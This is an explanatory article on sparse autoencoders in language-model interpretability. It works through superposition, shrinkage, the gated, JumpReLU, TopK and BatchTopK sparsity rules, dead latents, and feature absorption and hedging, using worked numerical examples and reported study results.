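# Improving sparse autoencoders to yield monosemantic units, and what it costs in computing

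## Neurons with several meanings and the sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger one as a sum of a few parts, chosen from a long list. Its users hope that each part stands for a single concept, such as Arabic script or a closing bracket, so that a person can tell from the active parts what information the larger network holds at that moment. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a network computes its outputs. Since 2023 researchers have proposed many changes to how SAEs are trained. Some of these changes need a great deal of computing. Researchers disagree about whether the changes bring the parts closer to having one meaning each, partly because they have no agreed test for it.

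The larger network is usually a language model, which predicts the next piece of a text. The model splits the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds a list of numbers for each token, often hundreds or thousands of them, called the token's activation at that layer. In some places each number is the output of a neuron, a unit that multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds them up and applies a simple function to the total. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The output of a single neuron is also called an activation. In other places the list is the residual stream, a running total to which each layer adds its result.

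Researchers can record every neuron in a neural network at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and try any input they like, as Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* points out. It is harder to know what the recorded numbers mean. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images built to excite it show whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny bonnets, rather than some subtle feature that cats and cars share. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text.

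Neurons with several meanings are called polysemantic, while a unit that responds to only one concept is monosemantic. Polysemantic neurons make it hard to understand a network one connection at a time, because each connection can link many pairs of meanings. Olah and colleagues note that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, the single connection between them is in effect 25 connections.

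### Superposition

The best-known explanation for why training produces neurons with several meanings is the superposition hypothesis, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) worked out on very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. In this literature, a feature is a property of the input that the model represents, usually as a direction, meaning a fixed pattern of numbers that the model adds to the activation in proportion to how strongly the property is present. Features whose directions are at right angles do not interfere with one another, but an activation of 500 numbers has room for only 500 such directions. The hypothesis is that models store more features than that by letting the directions overlap.

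Three features in two dimensions are enough to see it. Take a layer whose activation holds just two numbers, and give the features A, B and C arrows 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

This equilateral triangle is the best arrangement when the three features matter equally and occur equally rarely. If only A is present, at strength 1, the activation is (1, 0). We read a feature back by multiplying the activation by that feature's arrow, number by number, and adding the products. This gives 1 for A and −0.5 each for B and C, although neither B nor C is present. These false readings are called interference, and they do no harm here because a ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. If A and B are both present at strength 1, the activation is (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B and −1 for C, so A and B are each read at half strength. If all three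 are present at strength 1, the arrows cancel and the activation is (0, 0), the same as if none were present. Both of the layer's numbers are also polysemantic, since the first changes with all three features and the second with B and C.

The harm from this interference depends on how often features occur together. If each feature is present on one token in a hundred, independently of the others, only about one in a hundred of the tokens that carry any feature carry more than one; if each is present on half of all tokens, well over half do. So superposition helps when features are sparse. Elhage and colleagues trained networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When five equally important features were each present 5% of the time, the network kept all five and arranged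 them as a regular pentagon. A purely linear network, with no ReLU to filter out the interference, never benefits from storing more features than it has dimensions.

These were toy networks, and the paper leaves open how much carries over to real ones. Superposition is also not the only way a neuron can become polysemantic, as Bricken and colleagues show with a counterexample. A model has a single on-off neuron and sees four equally common contexts that never overlap, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires for one context only, the model predicts that context's token perfectly and splits its probability equally among the other three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron fires for two contexts, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. The neuron with two meanings therefore gives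 the better model, even without superposition. (Nick Cammarata, a co-author of *Zoom In*, went further in 2026 and argued that superposition may not be the cause of polysemanticity at all.) The counterexample and failed attempts to train models with monosemantic neurons persuaded Bricken and colleagues to leave the model as it is and decompose its activations afterwards.

### The basic autoencoder

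If an activation is a sum of a few vectors from a long list, then recovering the features means finding that list. This problem is called sparse dictionary learning, and there are stronger algorithms for it than the autoencoder. Bricken and colleagues preferred the autoencoder because it can handle billions of activations, and because a stronger algorithm might recover features that the model itself, built from simple layers, cannot use.

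The autoencoder has one hidden layer. Its units are latents (some authors call them neurons or features as well, which causes endless confusion). Write x for the activation. The encoder computes one number per latent:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

Each row of the matrix W_enc is a pattern that its latent looks for, and b_enc holds an adjustable offset for each latent. The ReLU sets to zero every latent whose total comes out negative. The decoder then rebuilds the activation:

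x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the arrow belonging to one latent, so x̂ is a weighted sum of the arrows of whichever latents are active, plus a constant. Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss small, averaged over a great many tokens:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (z₁ + z₂ + … )

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, grows with the total activity of the latents, and λ sets its weight. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* that a high λ drives more latents to zero and loses information, while a low λ gives a faithful reconstruction but leaves the latents less sparse and harder to interpret. The arrows usually have a fixed length of 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making the latents tiny and the arrows very long.

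The triangle example is small enough to work by hand. Suppose the autoencoder has three latents, with A, B and C as both the encoder's rows and the decoder's columns, no offsets, and λ = 0.1. If feature A is present at strength 2, the input is x = (2, 0). The encoder's totals are 2, −1 and −1, which the ReLU turns into z = (2, 0, 0). The decoder returns (2, 0), so the error is zero and the loss is just the penalty, 0.2. If the first latent were 1.95 instead of 2, the loss would be lower, at 0.0025 + 0.195 = 0.1975. The L1 penalty therefore pulls latents below their true strength, a bias that later sparsity rules were designed to remove.

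When A and B are active together, x = (0.5, 0.87). The encoder computes 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so z = (0.5, 0.5, 0), and the decoder returns half of x. A single weighted sum per latent cannot undo the interference for every pair of features. The table compares the encoder's output with some other ways of writing the same activation.

| How to write x = (0.5, 0.87) | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
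| Encoder's answer: A at 0.5, B at 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| True strengths: A at 1, B at 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| One latent only: A at 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| A fourth latent pointing along A + B, at 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Almost every paper describes an autoencoder with three quantities: width, L0 and explained variance. Width is the number of latents, here 3. Dividing it by the number of entries in the activation vector, here 2, gives the expansion factor, 1.5. L0 is the average number of latents active on one token. It is also 1.5 here, because one latent was active on the first input and two on the second. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction reproduces. It equals one minus the ratio of the total squared error to the total squared distance of the activations from their mean. Over the two inputs, the total squared error is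 0.25 and the total squared distance is 1.5, so the explained variance is 1 − 0.25/1.5, or 83%.

Lowering L0 usually makes the reconstruction worse, because two arrows can build everything that one can, since the second can stay at zero, and can also build things that one cannot. In the example, allowing only latent A on the second input raises the error from 0.25 to 0.75 and lowers explained variance to 50%. An autoencoder that reconstructs better but uses more latents per token is not clearly an improvement, so researchers compare autoencoders at equal L0 or plot reconstruction error against L0.

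### The first experiments

In 2022 Lee Sharkey and colleagues at Conjecture, an AI safety company, posted *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They made artificial activations from known feature directions, with twice as many features as dimensions. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to occur together. They then trained the plain L1 autoencoder and measured how closely the nearest learned direction matched each true one. To their slight surprise, it recovered nearly all of them across an almost tenfold range of penalties and at widths from one to eight times the true number of features. When the penalty was too weak, though, the autoencoder reconstructed the activations well but recovered the features badly.

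On a small six-layer language model, the results were unclear. Autoencoders of different widths learned quite different latents, and the team could not tell whether it had found the right settings. The team also warned in the Conjecture report that extracting features from the largest models might take more computing than training them. That warning relied on a very tentative estimate of over 100,000 features in a model with 256 dimensions, which Sharkey later regretted publishing. He also came to suspect that the autoencoders had not been trained for long enough.

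Two papers in autumn 2023 applied the method to language models with more success. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023), a project supervised by Sharkey, dealt mainly with the residual streams of two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. The team scored latents automatically. GPT-4 described a latent from texts on which it fired, and a language model used the description to predict the latent's activity on other texts. The score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity. Latents scored well above single entries of the activation, random directions, and the directions found by two classical statistical methods, principal and independent component analysis. Their advantage shrank with depth. By layer 4 independent component analysis did about as well, and in the final layer the latents had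 almost no advantage. This may be a weakness of the scoring rather than of the latents, since units in late layers often make most sense through their effect on the output, which the scoring model was not given.

Bricken and colleagues, at Anthropic, chose the simplest model they could not already explain, a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons. They trained autoencoders with widths from 512 to 131,072 on 8 billion of its activations. Most of their analysis concerns one run with 4,096 latents, of which 168 were dead, meaning they never fired on 100 million examples. One author graded a sample of neurons and latents, without knowing which was which, on how well an explanation fitted at both weak and strong levels of activity. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the annotator could not form a hypothesis. The median latent scored 12, and anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable.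 The gap is large, but it comes from one annotator's scores for 162 units. Replacing the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions kept 79% of the layer's contribution to the model's predictions, so the autoencoder missed about a fifth of that contribution.

### What "monosemantic" can mean

Literally, "monosemantic" means that a latent responds to one concept. But papers use the word for at least three different claims, and often present evidence for one as evidence for another.

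The weakest claim is that the latent is easy to describe. Automated scores measure this, but a latent with several meanings can still score well. Of the first five latents that Cunningham and colleagues list for one layer, the highest score, 0.57, goes to one described as responding to the number 5 and, more weakly, to personal names and some nouns. The description predicts the latent's activity fairly well because it names more than one thing.

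A stricter claim is that the latent fires only for one concept and for every instance of it. Bricken and colleagues tested these two properties, specificity and sensitivity, separately on a latent for Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fires. That share rises from 25% when the latent is barely active to 98% when it is strongly active. The latent is therefore specific, at least when strongly active, but it is less sensitive. In several of the sampled texts it did not fire on the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and a different Arabic latent fired in exactly those places. Cunningham and colleagues found the same with punctuation. One of their latents fires almost only on apostrophes, but not on all of them; others cover those in "we'll" and in "don't". Anyone who used this latent to detect apostrophes would therefore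 miss some.

The strongest claim is that the latent matches a unit the model uses. Since the autoencoder's only input is activations, it could pick up patterns in the text that play no part in the model's computation. When Bricken and colleagues subtracted the Arabic latent, the model predicted Arabic tokens less well, and when they held it at its maximum, the model produced matching text. This is decent evidence of a causal role, but it doesn't prove that the model works in these units. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes how an edit can mislead. A direction may combine a part that tracks the concept but doesn't influence the output with a normally dormant part that does. Editing along that direction then changes the answer through a route the model was not using before. Descriptions of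 latents are no more reliable as evidence. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) reports broadly similar quality scores for autoencoders trained on ordinary models and on models with random weights, which have learned nothing. Looking back, Sharkey thought that autoencoders probably do not find the features that matter most to the model's workings, and that the ones they find are too fine-grained.

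The training loss rewards none of these properties directly. It combines squared error with a penalty on activity, and as Lamsiyah and colleagues stress, minimizing it is different from recovering a particular structure. The last row of the table shows how an autoencoder can lower the loss without recovering the right structure. If A and B often occur together, a latent pointing along their sum reproduces the activation perfectly at half the penalty of using separate latents for A and B. The loss falls, but the latent represents a mixture of two concepts. Sparsity is a good proxy for monosemanticity only to the extent that the model's features are themselves sparse and do not occur together too often.

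This leaves anyone who wants to improve an autoencoder without a reliable way to measure progress. Bricken and colleagues tried a measure of total information, but it did not generally track how interpretable the latents looked. They instead used a combination of reconstruction error, firing frequencies, toy models and their own inspection of the latents, and they trusted human judgement more than any metric they had.

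## Changes to the rule that enforces sparsity

The L1 penalty lowers the values of active latents, an effect researchers call shrinkage or feature suppression. Most of the new autoencoder designs of 2024 began as attempts to eliminate shrinkage.

### Shrinkage

Take a single latent with an arrow of length 1, and a feature present at strength x. If the latent has the value z, the loss is

(x − z)² + λz

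The loss is lowest where its slope, −2(x − z) + λ, equals zero, which gives

z = x − λ/2

With x = 1 and λ = 0.2, the best value is therefore 0.9, although z = 1 would reconstruct the input perfectly. (The same formula gives the value of 1.95 in the triangle example, where λ was 0.1.) The penalty subtracts the same amount from every feature, so weak features lose the largest share of their value. A feature of strength 0.2 loses half its value, and one weaker than 0.1 is set to zero.

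Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, looked for shrinkage in Pythia-70M, using an autoencoder with 2,048 latents for each of six layers. In five of the layers, the reconstructions were on average less than 90% as long as the original activations. They then froze the encoder, so that the same latents fired on the same tokens, and retrained the decoder together with one scaling factor per latent, without any penalty. Squared error fell by 9%, and replacing the activations with reconstructions harmed the model's predictions 24% less, so most of the error remained. The formula was also incomplete, because it implies that shrinkage doesn't depend on how often a feature occurs, yet frequent latents needed more correction than rare ones of the same strength.

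### Gated autoencoders

In April 2024 came a design that builds the correction into training. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, start from the observation that the encoder has to detect which features are present and also estimate how strong they are. Detection needs a sparsity penalty, but in estimation the penalty only causes bias. Their gated SAE computes two numbers for each latent:

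gate = W_gate (x − b_dec) + b_gate

magnitude = ReLU(W_mag (x − b_dec) + b_mag)

A latent equals its magnitude if its gate is above zero, and 0 otherwise. Each row of W_mag is the matching row of W_gate multiplied by a learned scale, which saves parameters and means that each latent still responds to only one pattern. The L1 penalty applies to the positive part of the gate and not to the magnitude.

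A gate is either open or closed, so a small change in its weights usually doesn't change the output, and the reconstruction error can't be used to train those weights. The loss therefore has a third term, which measures how well the decoder could rebuild the activation from the gate values. This term uses a frozen copy of the decoder, because the gate values are shrunken and training on them would distort the real one. Running the decoder twice increases the compute for each training step by about 50%, so the team gave the ordinary autoencoders 50% more latents to keep the comparison fair.

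The gated version still did better on all three models tested: a one-layer model, Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B. At many places in these models, it preserved the model's predictions equally well with half the L0, and shrinkage disappeared. In a further experiment on the one-layer model, Rajamanoharan and colleagues took an ordinary trained autoencoder, froze the directions of its encoder and decoder, and learned only a new scale and offset for each latent. This removed the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the gap to the gated version. They conclude that most of the benefit comes from better directions. If so, the L1 penalty had been harming what the latents represent as well as how strongly they activate.

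They also concede that part of the advantage might be easy to get by pruning barely active latents from ordinary autoencoders after training. Ordinary autoencoders tend to have many such latents, which raise L0 but add little to the reconstruction.

### A learned threshold

With shared weights, a gated encoder is equivalent to an ordinary encoder with a different activation function, called JumpReLU. Write a for a latent's pre-activation, the total that the encoder computes before applying any rule. Then

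z = a if a > θ, and z = 0 otherwise

where each latent has its own threshold θ. A plain ReLU has only the offset to work with. Suppose a latent's pre-activation is 1 when its feature is present and 0.3 when it is absent, because of interference from other features. Lowering the offset by 0.3 removes the false reading but also cuts the true one to 0.7. A JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5 returns 0 and 1.

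In July 2024 Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, trained such thresholds directly and replaced the L1 penalty with a penalty on the number of active latents:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (number of active latents)

For a single latent, keeping a feature of strength x now adds λ to the loss, and dropping it adds x². With λ = 0.2, a feature of strength 1 keeps its full value, and only features weaker than √0.2, about 0.45, disappear. Lowering a value without removing it no longer reduces the penalty. *AbsTopK* (2025) proves more generally that each activation function corresponds to a particular penalty, with ReLU corresponding to L1 and JumpReLU to a count of active latents.

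The catch is again the gradient, the slope of the loss that training follows downhill. If θ moves from 0.50 to 0.51, a token with a pre-activation of 0.8 or 0.2 gives exactly the same output as before, so on almost any single token the slope is zero. Averaged over many tokens, though, the loss does change, because a few tokens have pre-activations between 0.50 and 0.51 and now lose the latent. Each of them saves λ and, as a rule, adds some reconstruction error. The slope of the average loss is therefore

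(average rise in error from dropping the latent − λ) × (density of pre-activations at θ)

Training estimates which way to move the threshold θ from the tokens whose pre-activations fall inside a narrow window around it. If the penalty per active latent, λ, is 0.05, the threshold rises when dropping the latent on those tokens would add an average of 0.03 to the squared error, and falls when it would add 0.08. A very narrow window catches few tokens and gives noisy estimates, while a wide one gives biased estimates. The team chose a width of 0.001, for activations scaled to a mean square of 1. This method is called a straight-through estimator, and it substitutes an artificial slope for a step that has none. The count penalty doesn't affect the encoder and decoder weights, which are trained only to reconstruct the input.

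The tests covered three layers of Gemma 2 9B, with autoencoders of about 131,000 latents trained on 8 billion tokens. At equal L0, JumpReLU preserved the model's predictions better than gated autoencoders did, and as well as or slightly better than TopK, a design published a month earlier. It also takes little compute to train, since it needs neither a second pass through the decoder nor any sorting. Rajamanoharan and colleagues call JumpReLU a mild improvement.

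### A fixed number of active latents

TopK removes the sparsity penalty. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) revived an idea from 2013 by keeping the k largest pre-activations on each token, setting the rest to zero, and training on squared error alone. This fixes L0 at k, whereas with an L1 penalty researchers have to try several values of λ to get the L0 they want. TopK also behaves like a JumpReLU whose threshold changes with each token so that exactly k latents pass.

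A fixed k gives every token the same number of latents, even though some tokens presumably carry more information than others. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this drawback. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, relax the rule. BatchTopK keeps the n × k largest pre-activations across a batch of n tokens, so the number of latents can vary between tokens. The table shows the rules applied to two tokens and four latents.

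| Rule | Token 1: pre-activations 2.0, 0.6, 0.3, −0.5 | Token 2: pre-activations 1.5, 1.2, 0.8, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 2.0, 0.6, 0.3, 0 | 1.5, 1.2, 0.8, 0.1 |
| JumpReLU, thresholds 0.5, 0.7, 0.2, 0.5 | 2.0, 0, 0.3, 0 | 1.5, 1.2, 0.8, 0 |
| TopK, k = 2 | 2.0, 0.6, 0, 0 | 1.5, 1.2, 0, 0 |
| BatchTopK, k = 2 | 2.0, 0, 0, 0 | 1.5, 1.2, 0.8, 0 |

On the first token, JumpReLU keeps the 0.3 and drops the 0.6 because the third latent has a low threshold and the second has a high one. TopK keeps the 0.6 and drops the 0.3 because it compares only their raw sizes. BatchTopK keeps the four largest values across the two tokens, three of which are on the second token. None of the rules changes the values it keeps, including ReLU, which passes the 2.0 through unchanged. Shrinkage occurs because training with an L1 penalty lowers the pre-activations themselves.

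With BatchTopK, which latents are active for a token depends on the other tokens in the batch. After training, Bussmann and colleagues therefore switch to a fixed threshold, which is the smallest activation kept in each batch (0.8 in the table), averaged over many batches. When used this way, a BatchTopK autoencoder is a JumpReLU autoencoder with one threshold for all latents.

Gao and colleagues tested TopK on GPT-2 small and GPT-4. At a width of 32,768, it reconstructed activations better than ReLU autoencoders at equal L0, and about as well as gated ones. To check for shrinkage, they kept the same latents active and searched for the activation values that gave the best reconstruction. The values tended to rise in ReLU autoencoders but not in TopK autoencoders. As in the gated experiment, the better values closed only part of the gap between ReLU and TopK. TopK autoencoders become tuned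 to the k used in training, so reconstruction gets worse if a user allows many more latents to be active. Adding a second, smaller loss term computed with four times as many active latents fixes this, but makes reconstruction at k slightly worse.

BatchTopK beat TopK on GPT-2 small, at widths from 3,072 to 24,576, and on Gemma 2 2B, at a width of 16,384. The number of active latents on a token ranged from one to more than 80. The lowest counts were on the marker that opens each text, where there is little to represent. BatchTopK also beat JumpReLU on every measure on GPT-2 small. On Gemma 2 2B it had lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU at every setting, but it preserved the model's predictions better only at the lowest, k = 16. These runs used 1 billion training tokens, an eighth as many as in *Jumping Ahead*, so they may not show JumpReLU at its best.

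Bussmann and colleagues put more weight on convenience. With BatchTopK, a researcher chooses the average L0 in advance, whereas JumpReLU needs a compute-intensive search for the right λ. This is an advantage over the standard JumpReLU loss, but *Jumping Ahead* also describes a loss that penalises distance from a target L0, which removes much of the need for a search.

JumpReLU and BatchTopK were both still in common use in 2026. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses JumpReLU, partly because it lets the number of active latents vary between tokens, and *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses BatchTopK for every autoencoder it trains. Newer proposals loosen the rule further. *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (2026) replaces the fixed k with sparsemax, a function that sets the number of active latents separately for each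 input. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) learns the shape of the activation function during training. On Gemma 2 2B, at an L0 of 20 or 40, its results are close to those of TopK on most measures, which suggests that changing the activation function alone would bring little further improvement at these settings.

### Dead latents

A dead latent adds nothing to the reconstruction and usually cannot recover. If its pre-activation is negative on every token, or never among the k largest, a small change in its weights has no effect on the loss, so training does not change them. The L1 penalty makes the problem worse. An early 2024 update in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online journal, reports that the penalty kills latents before they reach a useful direction, and calls this a constant struggle.

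Dead latents waste more compute as autoencoders get wider. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died when they took no precautions, and they cite an Anthropic autoencoder in which only 12 million of 34 million latents were alive. Training such an autoencoder uses compute on all the latents, including the dead ones, and reconstruction is noticeably worse than the nominal width would suggest.

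The oldest remedy is resampling, which Bricken and colleagues used in 2023: at intervals during training, give the dead latents new starting weights and let them try again. Gao and colleagues rely on two other measures. They start each latent's encoder row parallel to its decoder arrow, so that at the outset a latent looks for the same direction that it writes. They then add an auxiliary loss called AuxK. Training marks a latent as dead after about 10 million tokens of silence. On each token, AuxK takes the error left over by the live latents, e = x − x̂, and lets the dead latents with the highest pre-activations, typically 512 of them, try to reconstruct it. If their attempt is ê, the addition to the loss is

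(1/32) · ‖e − ê‖²

AuxK gives the dead latents a gradient that trains them to reconstruct what the rest of the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. It adds only about 10% to the computing because it reuses the encoder's output. With both measures, 7% of latents were dead in the largest autoencoder, which had 16 million latents and was trained on GPT-4.

JumpReLU autoencoders had few dead latents in the Gemma 2 9B tests without any such aid. Dead latents do not explain TopK's lead over ReLU, because Gao and colleagues resampled their ReLU autoencoders, which then had no more dead latents than the TopK ones.

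### Effects on interpretability

Nearly all the gains so far are in reconstruction, or in how well the model predicts text from the reconstruction, at a given L0. Gao and colleagues explain that this cannot be the goal in itself, because an autoencoder with unlimited width and k = 1 could assign a separate latent to every possible activation. It would reconstruct perfectly with one active latent per token without finding any structure. Researchers have to test separately whether the latents have clearer meanings, and the original papers report much less on this.

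To test the gated design, raters judged whether 342 latents from Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B were interpretable, without knowing which type of autoencoder each came from. They answered no, maybe or yes, scored as 0, 1 and 2. Gated latents averaged 0.13 higher than the others (90% confidence interval 0 to 0.26, p = 0.06). This is weak evidence for a small improvement, and the researchers claim only that gated latents are at least comparable in interpretability.

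In the JumpReLU study, five raters judged whether latents were mostly monosemantic, giving 405 ratings across 81 autoencoders. Gated, TopK and JumpReLU latents received similar ratings. A larger automated test used Gemini Flash to score 1,000 latents from each of 154 autoencoders, with the same kind of scoring that Cunningham and colleagues had used. JumpReLU latents scored slightly higher on average than gated latents, but scores within each type varied widely. Neither comparison included ordinary ReLU autoencoders.

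JumpReLU and TopK also produce more latents that fire on over 10% of tokens, and these tend to be harder to interpret. Such latents made up less than 0.06% of the total, or fewer than 80 in an autoencoder with 131,000.

Gao and colleagues provide the best evidence that a new rule made latents more specific. They used an automatic method that describes a latent as a set of short token patterns, such as a particular word followed by any other. On GPT-2 small, the patterns for TopK latents had more than 1.5 times the recall of those for ReLU latents, meaning that they matched a larger share of the latent's firings. Their precision, the share of pattern matches on which the latent fired, was only slightly lower. Gao and colleagues take this as a sign that TopK removes spurious weak firings. This is consistent with Bricken and colleagues' finding that their Arabic latent was far less specific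 when barely active. But a method based on token patterns can only describe simple latents, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that many random firings, especially in GPT-4, are still not adequately monosemantic.

Bussmann and colleagues expect BatchTopK latents to be about as interpretable as TopK latents because the designs are so similar. This is plausible, but they did not measure interpretability.

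Artificial data with known features allows a more direct check. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) found JumpReLU and BatchTopK almost equal, both in reconstruction and in how well their latents matched the true features. When the features varied widely in strength, the old L1 autoencoder recovered their directions better than any newer design, although its latents were not the most accurate at detecting when a feature was present. In the standard setting, Matryoshka autoencoders, which change what groups of latents have to reconstruct, matched the true features best but reconstructed the activations comparatively poorly.

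## Split, absorbed and mixed features, and the training changes aimed at them

An autoencoder can reconstruct activations exactly with very few active latents and still have the wrong latents. In the triangle example, a single latent along A + B gave the lowest loss by mixing two features. Language offers many ways to lower the loss with wrong latents, because its features are seldom independent. For example, every comma is a punctuation mark, and the word "short" always starts with S. Researchers call the resulting faults splitting, absorption and hedging, and several newer designs are meant to prevent them.

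### Splitting and absorption

As an autoencoder gets wider, several narrow latents often replace a broad one. Bricken and colleagues (2023) called this feature splitting. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) give an example from Gemma 2 2B, where one latent fires on tokens that start with a lowercase l and another on those that start with a capital L. They don't regard this as a serious problem, since anyone looking for "starts with L" can find both latents.

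Splitting makes it doubtful that there is one correct list of units to find, and Leask, Bussmann and colleagues raise this doubt in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) cite that paper's finding that when the width was doubled, only a third of the latents in the larger autoencoder represented new concepts. The rest covered the smaller autoencoder's concepts more sparsely.

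Absorption is more harmful because it leaves exceptions that a latent's typical examples don't show. Suppose a parent feature p is "starts with S" and a child feature c is the word "short". Their directions have length 1 and are at right angles, both features occur at strength 1, and c never occurs without p. The activation is then p + c on "short" and p on other words that start with S. The table compares two autoencoders, each with two latents.

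| Autoencoder | Active on p | Active on p + c | L0 on p + c | L1 on p + c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | parent latent at 1 | parent latent at 1, child latent at 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Absorbed | parent latent at 1 | merged latent at 1.41 | 1 | 1.41 |

The merged latent's arrow has length 1 and points along p + c, which has length √2, so the latent needs the value 1.41. Both autoencoders reconstruct both inputs exactly, but the sparsity term is lower for the wrong one. The parent latent must now be zero on "short". An encoder row of p − c achieves this, because its total is 1 on p and 1 − 1 = 0 on p + c. The parent latent then detects "starts with S, except in the word short".

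*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) proves that absorption lowers the L1 penalty whenever the parent's strength is a fixed multiple of the child's. In the example, L1 falls by 29%. Chanin and colleagues' proof lets the merged arrow grow to length √2, so L1 falls further, from 2 to 1. The sparsity rules of 2024 don't prevent absorption either. In the example, absorption halves a penalty on the number of active latents, a larger drop than the 29% for L1. With TopK, absorption frees one of the k places for another feature, as Jin, Wang and colleagues point out in *C²R* (2026).

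Chanin and colleagues tested whether this happens in real models using a concept with known right answers, the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by further words to spell, and recorded the residual stream at each word. For every letter they trained a probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples to read one concept from the activations. They then looked for the matching latents in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of autoencoders, at widths of about 16,000 and 65,000. None of the autoencoders identified first letters as well as the probes did.

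One latent in layer 3 looks like a good detector for "starts with S", with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.81. But it doesn't fire on "short", although the probe classifies that word correctly and the model can spell it. A latent that responds to variants of "short" fires instead. Its direction is only about a fifth as similar to the probe's direction as the main latent's is, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of "starts with S" to the activation.

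Silencing the "short" latent damaged the model's spelling of "short" far more than silencing any other latent. But silencing it had no significant effect after the team removed the part of its vector that lay along the probe's direction. This is good causal evidence that the "short" latent had taken over the information about the first letter.

The team turned this test into a rate. It counts the words that the probe gets right, on which every first-letter latent stays silent and one other latent, partly aligned with the probe, has a much larger effect on the spelling than all the rest. Then

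absorption rate = (number of such words) / (number of words the probe gets right)

All of the hundreds of autoencoders tested had some absorption, including a few L1 and TopK autoencoders that the team trained on two other small models. The rate rose with width and with lower L0. The measured rate is probably too low, because it leaves out cases where several latents share the absorbed feature or where the main latent still fires weakly. Weak firing is likely to be common, because a merged latent represents parent and child in a fixed proportion, and the parent latent has to correct the difference when their relative strengths vary. The measure also stops working after layer 17, where the model has already moved the spelling information to a later token. First letters are also a single, unusual family of concepts, so the rate is weak evidence of how often absorption affects other latents,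 such as one for deception.

### Hedging

Absorption requires a latent for each of the two features. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) describes what happens when an autoencoder is too narrow to have both latents.

Suppose that one latent tracks a feature f₁. Another feature f₂, at right angles to it, has no latent and is present on half of the tokens where f₁ is, and never elsewhere. Both occur at strength 1, and the latent has the value 1 whenever f₁ is present. If its arrow is f₁ alone, the reconstruction is perfect on half of these tokens and misses f₂ on the other half, for an average squared error of 0.5. Now add an amount b of f₂ to the arrow. The error is (1 − b)² where f₂ is present and b² where it is absent, so the average is

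½(1 − b)² + ½b²

This error is lowest at b = 0.5, where it equals 0.25. The wrong arrow, f₁ + 0.5f₂, has half the error of the right one. (If the latent's value can vary between tokens, the best arrow is f₁ + 0.62f₂, with an error of 0.19.) The latent fires on the same tokens with either arrow, so L0 does not change, and a stronger sparsity penalty would not help.

This can also happen when the features don't form a hierarchy. Chanin and colleagues found that a latent also takes in part of an untracked feature that is positively correlated with its own, unless the L1 penalty is strong and the correlation is weak. If the two features are negatively correlated, the latent takes in a negative amount of the untracked one.

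Widening an autoencoder reduces hedging but worsens absorption. The reconstruction term causes hedging, and the sparsity term causes absorption.

Measuring hedging in a language model is harder, because nobody has a list of the features that lack a latent. Chanin and colleagues take a trained autoencoder, add 64 new latents and continue training. If an old latent contained part of a feature that now has its own latent, the old latent's direction should lose that part. They measure how far the old latents' directions move along those of the new latents, and compare this with movement along random directions and with movement in a copy trained for equally long without new latents.

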